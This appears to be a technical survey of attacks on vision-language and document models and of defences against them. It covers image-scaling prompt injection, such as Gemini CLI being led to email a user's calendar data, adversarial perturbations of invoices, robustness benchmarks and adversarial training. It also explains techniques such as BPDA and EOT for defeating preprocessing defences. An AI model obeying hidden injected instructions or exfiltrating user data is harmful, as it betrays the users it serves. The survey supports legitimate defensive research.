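The best-known demonstrations are in Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025). In one, a user uploads a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The reduced version, which the user never sees, contains written instructions. The assistant follows them and sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

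The scaling trick delivered the instructions, but a second weakness allowed them to leak data by email. Gemini CLI was connected to Zapier, a service that links applications, through a default configuration that approved every action without asking the user.

Trail of Bits showed similar attacks on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent service. The team first had to work out which method each system used to shrink images. The team's reported successes show that these products were vulnerable in 2025. However, it doesn't report how many attempts the attacks took, so the demonstrations don't establish how reliably an attacker could exploit the weakness.

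In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) repeatedly adjusted the image based on the target model's replies. They report success in 84.5% of cases across several scaling factors, compared with 32.1% for images prepared in advance.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, that contain hidden writing. They showed each one to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash at 512 by 512 pixels and again after shrinking it themselves. They counted an attack as successful if the model reported the hidden text only in the small version.

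| Width and height after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The attack needs extreme shrinking, and no useful document reader works with a page 64 pixels wide. Pix2Struct reduces our invoice to about 880 pixels wide. These pictures come from an image generator that has to produce a natural-looking scene, whereas Trail of Bits altered individual pixels to suit a known shrinking method. The steep fall in the table therefore doesn't apply to that kind of attack. The success measure tests only whether the model reports the text at full size, so it doesn't measure what people can see.

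The same pictures had little effect on what web agents did. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instructions in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for pictures from the baseline method. For GPT-4o, the rates of harmful action were 3.67% and 1.67%. With 300 cases, these gaps amount to five and six extra harmful actions, which could easily be due to chance.

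### Demonstrations and real losses

All of these results come from researchers who attacked systems to test them. The calendar leak was a staged demonstration on a real product. In another demonstration, Chen, Tsai and colleagues sent an image and a message to a working OpenClaw agent, connected to the chat service Discord, and got it to download and run a harmful script. Neither demonstration documents a crime or a financial loss.

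Trail of Bits, a security company, writes that the scaling weakness extends "far beyond" the products it lists, but it doesn't name the others or say how many it tested. The claim is plausible because shrinking images is routine, but it is weaker evidence than the demonstrations.

Fraud with a perturbed invoice would also be hard to recognise. The accounts department would find a legible page and a wrong amount in the payment system, as it would after an ordinary misreading. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the exact version of the model and the original file it read, since a printout or fresh scan could destroy the perturbation. If the model misreads that file but correctly reads both a clean copy of the page and copies with random noise of equal strength, tampering becomes the more likely explanation.

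## Tests with ordinary image damage

An invoice can also reach a model in poor condition with no attacker involved, because someone photographed it at an angle, stamped it or scanned it at low resolution. Good results on such pages say little about attacks, because the two kinds of test measure different quantities. For a page x, a question q and a correct answer y, they are

average-case loss = E over o in O of L( o(x), q, y )

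worst-case loss = max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( x + δ, q, y )

In the first expression, O is a set of natural distortions, such as blur or a crease, and E is the average over random draws from it. In the second, δ is any change that alters each pixel value by at most ε. For simplicity, L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a model's choice between a 1 and a 9 in our invoice total depends on 10,000 colour values. On the clean page, the model scores the 1 two points higher than the 9. Raising a single value by one brightness level widens this lead by 0.0005 points for half of the values and narrows it by the same amount for the other half. The table ignores the limits at pure black and white.

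| Change to the 10,000 values | Effect on the lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| All darker by 8 levels | None, because the effects cancel | Right |
| Each up or down by 8 levels at random | Typically 0.4 either way | Wrong about once in 3.5 million tries |
| Each moved 1 level in the harmful direction | Down by 5 | Wrong |

If O contains only the first two kinds of change, the average-case loss is practically zero. The worst-case loss is 1, even with a budget of a single level.

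A model can also pass the second test but fail the first. Heavy blur can change a pixel at the edge of a black letter by more than 100 levels, so a guarantee for changes of up to 8 levels would not cover it.

### Twelve kinds of damage

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RoDLA*, define robustness as average performance across perturbations, as opposed to performance under the worst one. They applied twelve distortions, each at three strengths, to three datasets, producing about 450,000 document images. Their effect score combines measures of image similarity with the errors of a standard layout detector, and a higher score means more damage.

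| Group | Distortions, with effect scores |
|---|---|
| Position and shape | Rotation (58.3), tilted perspective (34.5), warping (22.0) |
| Added content | Background pictures (26.7), text watermark (9.1) |
| Uneven ink or light | Thinned ink (15.6), uneven lighting (10.7), thickened ink (8.9) |
| Blur | Camera shake (16.3), poor focus (8.1) |
| Noise | Paper fibres (40.6), blotches (24.3) |

The order depends on the chosen strengths, and rotation comes first partly because its mildest setting is already 5 degrees. The models in this study only find the blocks on a page and don't read them. This may also explain the low score for watermarks, since a detector can still recognise a paragraph when a watermark hides some of its words. Even the detector the team designed to withstand these distortions fell from 96.0 to about 70 out of 100 on the largest dataset.

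Later benchmarks reuse much of this list. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied ten visual distortions, most from the same families, to charts and used tests with 42 volunteers to set the strengths. At the easy level, at least 90% of the volunteers could still read the chart and answer a question about it. The hard level was the strongest distortion at which at least one volunteer still could.

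Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 87.8% on clean charts to 85.5% at the easy level, 75.2% at the middle level and 49.9% at the hard level, where most people would also fail. Moured and colleagues write that every model lost at least 4% under easy distortions, but their table shows losses of 2.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 2.6 for GPT-4o. They also count numbers within 5% of the right one as correct, so "$1,259.00" would be accepted for our invoice.

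*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) covers a much wider range of damage, with 49 types of distortion and 133 settings, but it uses general image questions rather than documents.

### Reasoning about damaged text

In June 2026, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested 18 systems on questions that require both reading and reasoning. One set has 482 questions about documents, receipts, handwriting, street signs and similar images. The other has 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. They used five distortions at three strengths each:

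- glass blur, which scatters pixels as textured glass does
- motion blur
- elastic deformation
- colour shift, which moves the red, green and blue layers apart by a few pixels
- snow

They report each system's lowest accuracy across the 15 conditions as a share of its accuracy on clean images. The table also shows the accuracy calculated from that share.

| Model | Documents: clean | Documents: worst condition | Share kept | Charts and tables: clean | Charts and tables: worst condition | Share kept |
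|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7% | 74.3% | 92% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7% | 59.7% | 80% | 71.8% | 51.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | 79.7% | 69.7% | 88% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 62% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 54.2% | 41.7% | 77% | 49.4% | 31.2% | 63% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.8% | 46.8% | 84% | 55.5% | 40.9% | 74% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9% | 49.9% | 79% | 61.5% | 40.0% | 65% |

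Gemini 3 Flash was the most robust model, with or without its reasoning mode. Accuracy fell more on charts and tables than on documents, often because of colour shift. At full strength, colour shift made several models lose over 40% of their accuracy on clean images.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that neither size nor built-in reasoning reliably makes a model more robust. The result on size holds up reasonably well. InternVL's 38-billion-parameter model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the 14-billion-parameter one on both sets. But it still answered more document questions correctly in its worst condition, and the two were nearly level on charts and tables. Measuring robustness as a share of clean accuracy can make a model look fragile simply because its clean accuracy is higher.

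Their conclusion about reasoning is too negative for documents. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B kept 88% of its accuracy on damaged documents, while the standard version kept 77%. The gap was similar for the 4-billion-parameter pair. On charts and tables, the reasoning and standard versions kept about the same share of their accuracy, although the reasoning versions still got many more answers right. Asking three standard models to reason step by step also raised their accuracy on undamaged charts and tables, but it didn't consistently raise the share they kept.

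The results also depend on which distortions are tested. In a pilot with 18 candidate distortions and six models, glass blur cut accuracy by an average of 45% relative to clean images. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, cut it by 12%, darkening by 6% and reduced contrast by 4%. The team favoured distortions that did substantial damage and distinguished between the models, so distortions typical of ordinary office scans would probably lower accuracy less. They say they don't aim to simulate real damage. Testing distortions one at a time can also understate the harm they do together. For GPT-5.1, coarse pixels and snow together lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate effects.

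The "worst case" in this study is whichever of 15 preset conditions has the worst average result over all the questions. Suppose each condition spoiled a different 5% of a model's correct answers. The worst condition would then cause a loss of only 5%, although 75% of those answers would fail under at least one condition. An attacker can choose the most harmful change for each page from far more than 15 options.

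### Stamps, poor scans and photographs

A plain watermark alone can make a model answer some questions incorrectly, as the controls in Han and colleagues' watermark attack showed. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) combined a stamp with poor scan quality by turning clean PDFs into grey 72-dpi JPEG images with a diagonal "TESTING COPY" stamp and a running header. The same 72-billion-parameter model scored at least 0.756 out of 1 on all three measures when it worked from the page images, but no higher than 0.244 on any of them when it worked from text extracted by Tesseract.

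That is a large advantage for reading pixels directly, though a newer OCR program might have narrowed it. The test doesn't separate the effect of the stamp from the effect of the low resolution. At that resolution, an 11-point digit on our invoice would be about 8 pixels high. The researchers also found that the OCR-based system did better on their imitation scans than on the real scans they had copied.

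Resolution appears to matter more than noise in other tests too. *DenTab* (2026), which tests how well models recognize tables in dental cost estimates, found that strong blur and shrinking did the most harm, while JPEG compression had little effect and models largely tolerated Gaussian noise.

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) has the broadest comparison with real damage. Its benchmark, PureDocBench, has three versions of each of 1,475 pages: a clean one, one with simulated damage, and one with real damage. The real damage comes from processes such as photographing a printout, a photocopy or a screen, or sending a screenshot through social media. Because all three versions have the same content, a lower score must come from the condition of the image.

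| Type of model | Average loss, simulated damage | Average loss, real damage |
|---|---|---|
| Parsers with several stages | 5.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Specialist parsers with a single stage | 4.1 points | 13.0 points |
| General vision-language models | 1.8 points | 9.3 points |

Across all 58 models, the average loss was 3.3 points with simulated damage and 11.6 with real damage, on a scale of 100. The general models lost least, but they also differ from the specialists in size and training, so the number of stages may not be the reason. Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, lost only 4.2 points with real damage and rose from sixth place on clean pages to first. *WildDoc* (2025), which used four photographs of each document taken under different conditions, also reports large declines from the scores on existing benchmarks.

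### Pix2Struct and Donut on damaged pages

None of these benchmarks includes Pix2Struct or Donut, and no published benchmark appears to measure how accurately the two models read damaged pages. In *Unraveling the Truth*, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) tested MatCha, a chart model built on Pix2Struct, but only on ordinary charts. For their robustness tests, they redrew the charts in other styles and used five other models.

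*Nougat* (2023) gives a handful of examples, without scores, from the Nougat model, a close relative of Donut. In them, the model read scans of old textbooks noticeably worse than digital pages, though still with few errors, and it read a thesis scanned with a phone well.

Pinto and colleagues gave damaged pages to both Pix2Struct and Donut to test what the models had memorized. They had already tested the models on pages with the answers blanked out, and they repeated this test after changing the brightness by factors from 0.5 to 2, rotating the pages by 5 or 10 degrees, or shifting them by 20 or 100 pixels.

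The models still gave many of the memorised answers after the brightness changes, but fewer after rotations and shifts. Rewording the question reduced the number more than any of these image changes. Pinto and colleagues conclude that recalling an answer depends more on where things are on the page than on how bright they are.

Pix2Struct's preprocessing may contribute to this. Halving every pixel value also halves the mean and standard deviation, so normalisation cancels most of the change. Some of it remains because the header with the question stays white. Donut's preprocessing has no such correction.

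These counts don't measure accuracy. Rotating a page might stop a model from recalling a memorised name but leave it able to read a printed one. A model can also recall an answer from a page that is too dark to read.

### Training on damaged pages

One response to these losses is to train on damaged pages, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *WeVisDoc* when turning two sizes of Qwen3-VL into document parsers. The first stage of training used about 40 million examples, some with simulated creases, stains, faded ink, photocopying, shadows or camera blur. The team applied the effects in a physically plausible order and kept a damaged page only if its text was still readable.

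For the second stage, they looked for the kinds of pages on which the first-stage model still made mistakes, and built a set of about 5 million examples with more of those pages. The table shows the PureDocBench scores.

| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real damage | Loss from clean to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 72.0 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 12.4 |
| 4B, after the first stage | 79.3 | 75.2 | 65.1 | 14.3 |
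| 4B, after the second stage | 79.8 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 10.7 |
| 2B, before training | 66.4 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 12.3 |
| 2B, after the first stage | 78.9 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 15.7 |
| 2B, after the second stage | 79.4 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 13.8 |

Training raised scores on pages with real damage by 9.5 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller one, a substantial practical gain. Much of it seems to come from better parsing in general, because scores on clean pages also rose, by 7.8 and 13.0 points. The first stage, which introduced damaged pages, widened the gap between clean and damaged scores for both models. After the second stage, the gap was narrower than before training for the larger model but wider for the smaller one. Yu and colleagues didn't train a version without damaged pages, so we can't tell how much those pages contributed.

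They also did not test computed perturbations, and there is good reason to expect little resistance to them. This kind of training lowers the average loss over the damage that the software generates. In the example with 10,000 colour values, random noise would produce a harmful pattern about once in 3.5 million tries, so training would almost never include one and would do little to correct the weakness. Adversarial training instead computes harmful changes against the model as it learns.

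The second stage also froze the vision encoder's weights and trained only the language model. The encoder therefore produces the same vectors for a page as it did before, so a perturbation corrupts them just as much. The language model might have become better at handling corrupted vectors, but only an attack on the finished model could test that.

The scanned pages in Donut's pretraining must have included plenty of ordinary damage, yet Pintore and colleagues could make the model output a phrase they chose on most invoices.

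## Trials of adversarial training

Adversarial training attacks the model at every training step and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. It has worked well for page classifiers and has given vision-language models partial protection on photographs. Nobody appears to have published a trial on Pix2Struct, Donut or a similar document model.

### The objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as two nested problems. For a document model with weights θ, the objective is

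minimise over θ: E over (x, q, y) of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L( θ; φ(x + δ), q, y ) ]

The part in brackets is the worst-case loss for one page and question, and E averages it over the training data. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses the same objective for models that answer in text, where L is the cross-entropy of the correct answer's tokens.

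Nobody can compute the exact maximum loss for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD. Suppose the program samples our invoice, the question about the total and the answer "$1,250.00". The attack may change each pixel by up to 8 levels, and it takes three steps of 4 levels each. On the clean page, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11.

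Each attack step moves every pixel value 4 levels in the direction that raises the loss, within the budget. After three steps, the probability of the correct answer might be 0.05, which makes the loss 3.00. The weights stay fixed during these steps. The program then adjusts them to lower the loss, treating the altered page as an ordinary training example still labelled "$1,250.00". It discards the altered page afterwards because the next attack has to target the new weights.

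### The cost

An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass. Adversarial training with K attack steps takes about K + 1 of each, so it needs roughly four times as much computation with three attack steps and eleven times as much with ten. The true factor is a little lower because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights.

In Donut, the encoder would do most of this computation, since it has to process 4.9 million pixels each time. The small decoder would add little, as long as the training uses teacher forcing.

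The total computation also depends on whether the training starts from scratch. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a robust version of the image encoder CLIP from scratch on billions of captioned pictures. The training used two attack steps on small pictures at first and four on larger ones at the end, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusted the existing CLIP, using ten attack steps per picture but only two passes through the ImageNet photo collection. This took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

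### Page classifiers

Fronteau and colleagues provide the closest evidence on documents. In each round, they trained their two page classifiers on one attacked version of every training page, using the same 20-step attack as before with a budget of about 5 brightness levels.

| Network | Training | Correct on clean pages | Correct on attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | Ordinary | 90.8% | 0.0% |
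| EfficientNetB0 | Adversarial | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| ResNet50 | Ordinary | 89.0% | 0.3% |
| ResNet50 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 84.3% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than two points, and the attack then changed the result on only a few pages in a hundred. Fronteau and colleagues note that adversarial training seems far more effective on documents than on photographs. One likely reason is that black print and white paper differ by up to 255 brightness levels, so a change of 5 levels hides very little of the print.

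The task was also easy, since it had only 16 classes and the networks could probably tell them apart by layout. A robust classifier can therefore discard fine detail that a model needs to read an invoice total.

The attack changed the shrunken 240-pixel image directly, which was, if anything, a harsher test than attacking the full-size scan. If the software shrinks a page by averaging neighbouring pixels, changing each pixel in the scan by at most 5 levels changes each average by at most 5.

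A more serious doubt is whether 20 steps were enough. EfficientNet scored exactly 87.7% under one gradient step, 20 steps, and 20 steps with momentum. Perhaps very few pages had a harmful image within the budget, and every attack found the same ones. The result could also indicate gradient masking, where training hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the weakness.

Two other tests make gradient masking less likely. An attack that estimated gradients from the networks' output probabilities left 88.0% of pages correct for EfficientNet and 85.1% for ResNet. Perturbations made against one adversarially trained network lowered the other's accuracy by less than four points, even at a budget of 0.10. If training had only hidden the gradients, at least one of these attacks should have done better than the direct one, though neither was very strong. An attack with hundreds of steps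 from many random starting points, using a margin loss as well as cross-entropy, would be a better test.

### Patches, and the value of a longer attack

An older experiment with patches shows how much a longer attack can change the results. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) used colour images, 32 pixels wide, of everyday objects and German traffic signs. The patch was 8 pixels wide, could take any colours, and had to stay out of the centre so that it didn't hide the object.

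One network, trained on 25-step attacks with randomly placed patches, misclassified 18.1% of the object images under a 100-step attack, 37.9% under 500 steps and 57.2% under 1,000 steps. The error rate at 1,000 steps was about three times the rate at 100, so testing with only 100 steps would have made the defence look much stronger than it was.

For their main results, Rao and colleagues counted an image as a failure if any of 33 attacks on it succeeded. Some of these attacks ran for 1,000 steps. The table gives the share of images that failed when the attacker could also move the patch to the most harmful place.

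| Training | Objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Patches with random colours | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Attacked patches in one fixed place | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Attacked patches in random places | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Attacked patches that move to harmful places | 45.1% | 10.6% |

None of the adversarially trained networks lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy on clean images, and some gained slightly. Training with randomly coloured patches hardly helped on images of objects. Similarly, training on naturally damaged pages probably does little to protect against adversarial changes.

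The traffic-sign results are the clearest warning for document models. The network trained on a patch in one fixed place failed on 3.0% of signs when the patch stayed there, but on 85.6% when the attack put the patch in random places. A Donut model trained only against the bottom-right patch that Pintore and colleagues used could fail in the same way if an attacker moved the patch to the letterhead.

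### Robust encoders and the loss of fine detail

Most work on vision-language models has tried to make only the image encoder robust. The earliest method, TeCoA, trains CLIP to match adversarially altered ImageNet photographs with their class names. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) notes that the resulting encoder generalises poorly to other kinds of picture and makes vision-language models perform worse.

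Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, doesn't use class names. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the one in training, the loss for a picture x is

max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

The new encoder has to give an attacked picture nearly the same vector as the old encoder gave the clean one. The language model can then use the new encoder without further training.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested both encoders in LLaVA-1.5, an open model that joins CLIP to a language model. Their tests included TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, such as signs and labels, and VQAv2, which asks about pictures in general. The attacks could change each value by up to 4 levels, the same limit as in training.

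| Encoder | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 37.1% | 0.0% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 20.7% | 9.3% | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 27.6% | 10.9% | 68.3% | 30.5% |

With FARE, LLaVA lost about 25% of its clean score on text questions but only about 8% on general ones. With TeCoA, the losses were 44% and 15%. Reading depends on small strokes, and training an encoder to ignore slight pixel changes may make it ignore some of those strokes too. FARE also protects only CLIP's summary vector of the whole image, which would barely reflect a single digit on an invoice.

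The choice of training pictures seems to matter even more than the method. Malik and colleagues' 2026 study compared several robust encoders, each with its own fully trained LLaVA. The table gives their TextVQA scores. The attack at 8 levels is stronger. It tries several correct answers in turn and attacks the most resistant pictures again at higher numerical precision.

| Encoder | Adversarial training | Clean | Attack, 4 levels | Stronger attack, 8 levels |
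|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 42.9% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| FARE | Short, on ImageNet | 31.0% | 15.5% | 5.7% |
| AdvXL-H | Long, on captioned web pictures, then on ImageNet | 21.0% | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Long, on captioned web pictures | 39.0% | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Long, on captioned web pictures | 42.3% | 32.1% | 17.8% |

AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H differ mainly in the final training stage on ImageNet. That stage coincides with a halving of the clean TextVQA score, but only a 13% drop in the score for describing photographs. Training on ImageNet teaches an encoder to name objects, which rarely requires reading, so the encoder can easily lose the ability to read text. An encoder for invoices should therefore be adversarially trained on pages of text.

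AdvXLCLIP-H nearly matches ordinary CLIP on clean pictures but is about twice as large. AdvXLCLIP-L, which is the same size as CLIP, scores about four points lower. Wang and colleagues' robust encoder, which has the same size advantage as AdvXLCLIP-H, scored 45.1% on clean TextVQA questions, against 46.1% for CLIP. Robustness may therefore reduce clean accuracy more than these near-ties suggest. The scores under attack come from only 500 pictures per dataset, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance.

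Combining an ordinary encoder with a robust one doesn't avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA both ordinary CLIP and a large robust encoder. Compared with the robust encoder alone, the pair raised the clean TextVQA score from 24.3% to 46.2% but lowered the score under a 4-level attack from 16.0% to 9.0%, because the attacker only has to corrupt the visual tokens of the less robust encoder.

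The same study shows that resistance to attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to ordinary damage. Going from mild to severe loss of contrast cut the quality of photo descriptions by 96% with the robust encoder and 31% with ordinary CLIP. JPEG compression cut it by 2% with the robust encoder and 11% with ordinary CLIP. If the result on contrast also holds for documents, a robust document-reading model might do worse than an ordinary one on faint photocopies.

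### Chosen phrases are easier to stop than wrong answers

Robust encoders do much better against attacks meant to produce an exact phrase. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six phrases, such as a warning to sell stocks, using 25 photographs for each phrase. With 10,000 steps and a budget of 4 levels, all 150 attacks succeeded against the original CLIP and none against the TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at that budget. They used 10,000 steps because attacks with only 500 were much less successful, which would have made any defence look better.

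With FARE, attacks at the same budget still cut the TextVQA score from 27.6% to 10.9%. A defence could therefore stop every attempt to make the model output a chosen phrase and still leave many of its answers wrong.

The protection also weakens beyond the training budget. Wang and colleagues ran 60 such attacks on each model with a budget of 16 levels. The success rate was 65% with FARE, but 3.3% on a LLaVA model that they had adversarially trained as a whole with a budget of 8 levels.

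### Training the whole model

Wang and colleagues trained that model in two stages. They first made the encoder robust, then trained LLaVA to answer questions while attacking its next-token predictions. The second stage took a day and a half on 32 GPUs. Training with a budget of 8 levels raised the TextVQA score under an attack of the same size from 17.7% to 22.5%, but lowered the clean score from 42.7% to 38.2%.

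The second stage failed without the first. When Wang and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, they got a "completely crashed model". Malik and colleagues saw the same problem in 2026, when the training lowered average accuracy on clean questions from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under their strongest attack at zero. With a robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy under that attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered accuracy on clean questions by 2.5 points.

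In Malik and colleagues' main experiments, the encoder's weights stayed fixed during this stage. If an attack can turn a fragile encoder's tokens into almost anything, the language model may learn to guess from the question alone. That can't fully explain the failure, because Wang and colleagues let the encoder learn slowly and it still failed. Letting a robust encoder learn made the model less robust.

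A group that wanted to protect Donut would therefore be wise to start with the encoder. Training everything together might still work, since Fronteau and colleagues' classifiers also started from ordinary pretrained weights and became robust in a single stage. Malik and colleagues found that training with one attack step per example gave 27.3% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 30.2% for three steps and 29.8% for five. A first trial could use one step to save computation.

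### What a trial on documents would need

Pintore and colleagues list adversarial training for documents as future work. None of the studies of robust encoders tests DocVQA, and their models could hardly read our invoice, because most of them take 336 × 336 pixel images, in which a digit in the total would be about 3 pixels high.

*ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to adversarial training in name. Cao, Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to read text that people can make out but models often can't, such as mirrored words or letters built from dots. Its accuracy on their benchmark rose from 29.8% to 57.1%. The text is difficult because of its visible design, and the training never computes a perturbation against the model, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to PGD.

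Compute probably isn't the main obstacle to adversarially training Donut. Ten epochs on DocVQA's 50,000 questions, with three attack steps each, would take about 2 million passes through the model. FARE's training took about 28 million passes, but on much smaller images. The Donut run would process about seven times as many pixels, though Donut has fewer parameters than CLIP's encoder alone.

Choosing the attacks is harder. Pintore and colleagues' single-question attacks mostly did not change the other answers, so training on a perturbation aimed at the invoice total may do little to protect the due date. The training would have to include attacks on several wordings of each question the company asks. It should also use cross-entropy for Donut, because the margin loss gives no gradient when the model already answers correctly.

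A version of FARE could avoid this for Donut, whose visual tokens don't depend on the question, so one attack per page would cover every question. The company could train on old invoices without knowing the answers. This training would also oppose Han and colleagues' watermark attack on the visual tokens, though it would need a grouped loss like theirs to protect the worst-affected region. With Pix2Struct, each attack would still depend on the question in the header.

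Training would have to include patches in many positions and watermarks with different words, angles and coverage, as well as plain ones. Training only on faint changes across the whole page wouldn't be enough, because patches and watermark strokes can change pixels far more strongly. The answer must stay legible in every example, because if a patch hid the total and the label was still "$1,250.00", the model would learn to guess amounts that aren't visible.

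A model that resisted all of these could still fail against a stronger change or a new kind of mark. The training also would not help against image-scaling attacks or instructions printed on the page, because neither relies on the model misreading text.

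## Trials of input preprocessing, detection and certified defences

Adversarial training requires changing the model's weights. A company that can't retrain its model could alter each page before the model reads it, reject pages that look suspicious, or combine the answers from many altered copies. Altering the page takes little compute and often looks effective in a first test, but many such defences fail once the attacker accounts for them.

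### JPEG compression and grey-scale conversion

Fronteau and colleagues tried two preprocessing steps on their page classifiers. One compressed each page as a JPEG and decompressed it, which discards fine detail and might also discard a faint perturbation. The other replaced each pixel's three colour values with their average. The table gives the share of pages labelled correctly under the same perturbation budget as before (about 5 brightness levels). Without preprocessing, both 20-step attacks left less than 1% of pages correctly labelled.

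| Network | Preprocessing | Clean pages | One gradient step | 20 steps | 20 steps with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | JPEG | 86.8% | 17.6% | 78.8% | 6.7% |
| EfficientNetB0 | Grey-scale | 90.8% | 26.2% | 76.9% | 16.8% |
| ResNet50 | JPEG | 86.1% | 34.2% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| ResNet50 | Grey-scale | 89.0% | 26.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

With JPEG as the defence, EfficientNet's accuracy was 78.8% under the plain 20-step attack but 6.7% when the attack used momentum, which makes each step follow a running average of the gradients so far. Both attacks had the same budget and number of steps. The plain attack therefore missed harmful changes that existed for most pages, which made JPEG look like a stronger defence than it was.

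The grey-scale results are even less convincing. The pages in this dataset are already grey, so the conversion removes only the differences that an attack creates between the three colour channels. An attacker who raises all three values of a pixel by 5 also raises their average by 5, so the conversion leaves the perturbation intact. The 0.4% for ResNet fits this reasoning, and the 76.9% for EfficientNet is probably because the attack's search failed to find such a perturbation.

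JPEG compression also made the classifiers more vulnerable to perturbations computed on another network. One-step perturbations computed on an adversarially trained ResNet lowered EfficientNet's accuracy by 7 points without JPEG and by 15 points with it. Compression had already removed some of the detail that EfficientNet relied on, so perturbations may have been more likely to cause errors.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

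In EfficientNet's JPEG row, a one-step gradient attack did far more damage than a 20-step attack. The longer attack should do at least as well, so this is a sign of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this sign among several others, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or a much larger perturbation budget bringing no more success.

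"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Seven relied on gradient masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Two of the attack techniques apply directly to document preprocessing. Backward pass differentiable approximation handles steps without useful gradients, such as binarisation, by replacing them with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients. Expectation over transformation handles random steps, such as random resizing, by averaging gradients over many samples.

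One deals with steps that have no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. A pixel at 247 becomes 250, and so does a pixel at 246, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the real rounding when computing the model's output, but pretends that it does nothing when computing the gradient. If g is the preprocessing and f is the rest of the system, the approximation is

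∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

If this gradient points towards a darker pixel, a step of 5 changes 247 to 242, which rounds to 240, so the model receives 240 instead of 250. The approximation works as long as g(x) stays close to x, though the search may need more steps.

The other technique deals with random preprocessing, such as resizing each page by a random amount. A perturbation computed for one size may fail at the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over k random draws t₁, …, t_k:

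(1/k) × Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( tᵢ(x), q, y )

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques on photographs to attack defences based on JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and cropping and rescaling. Their targeted attacks succeeded every time. They also attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded images. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy in their strongest test and called a broader attack computationally impossible. An attack that averaged over the random choices reduced accuracy to zero while changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

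An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Fronteau and colleagues used standard attacks, so even the 6.7% may overstate how much JPEG protects EfficientNet.

### Shrinking the page

Resizing a page mixes neighbouring pixels, which can disrupt a perturbation computed for the original size. Han and colleagues tested this with their adversarial watermarks on 96 pages with 403 questions, limiting the length of each page's longer side. They optimised the watermark only at the original size in the standard attack and at several sizes in the multi-size attack. The table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong.

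| Model | Longer side | Plain watermark | Standard attack | Multi-size attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Original | 4.23% | 97.62% | 85.98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | At most 1,920 pixels | 7.65% | 25.33% | 40.90% |
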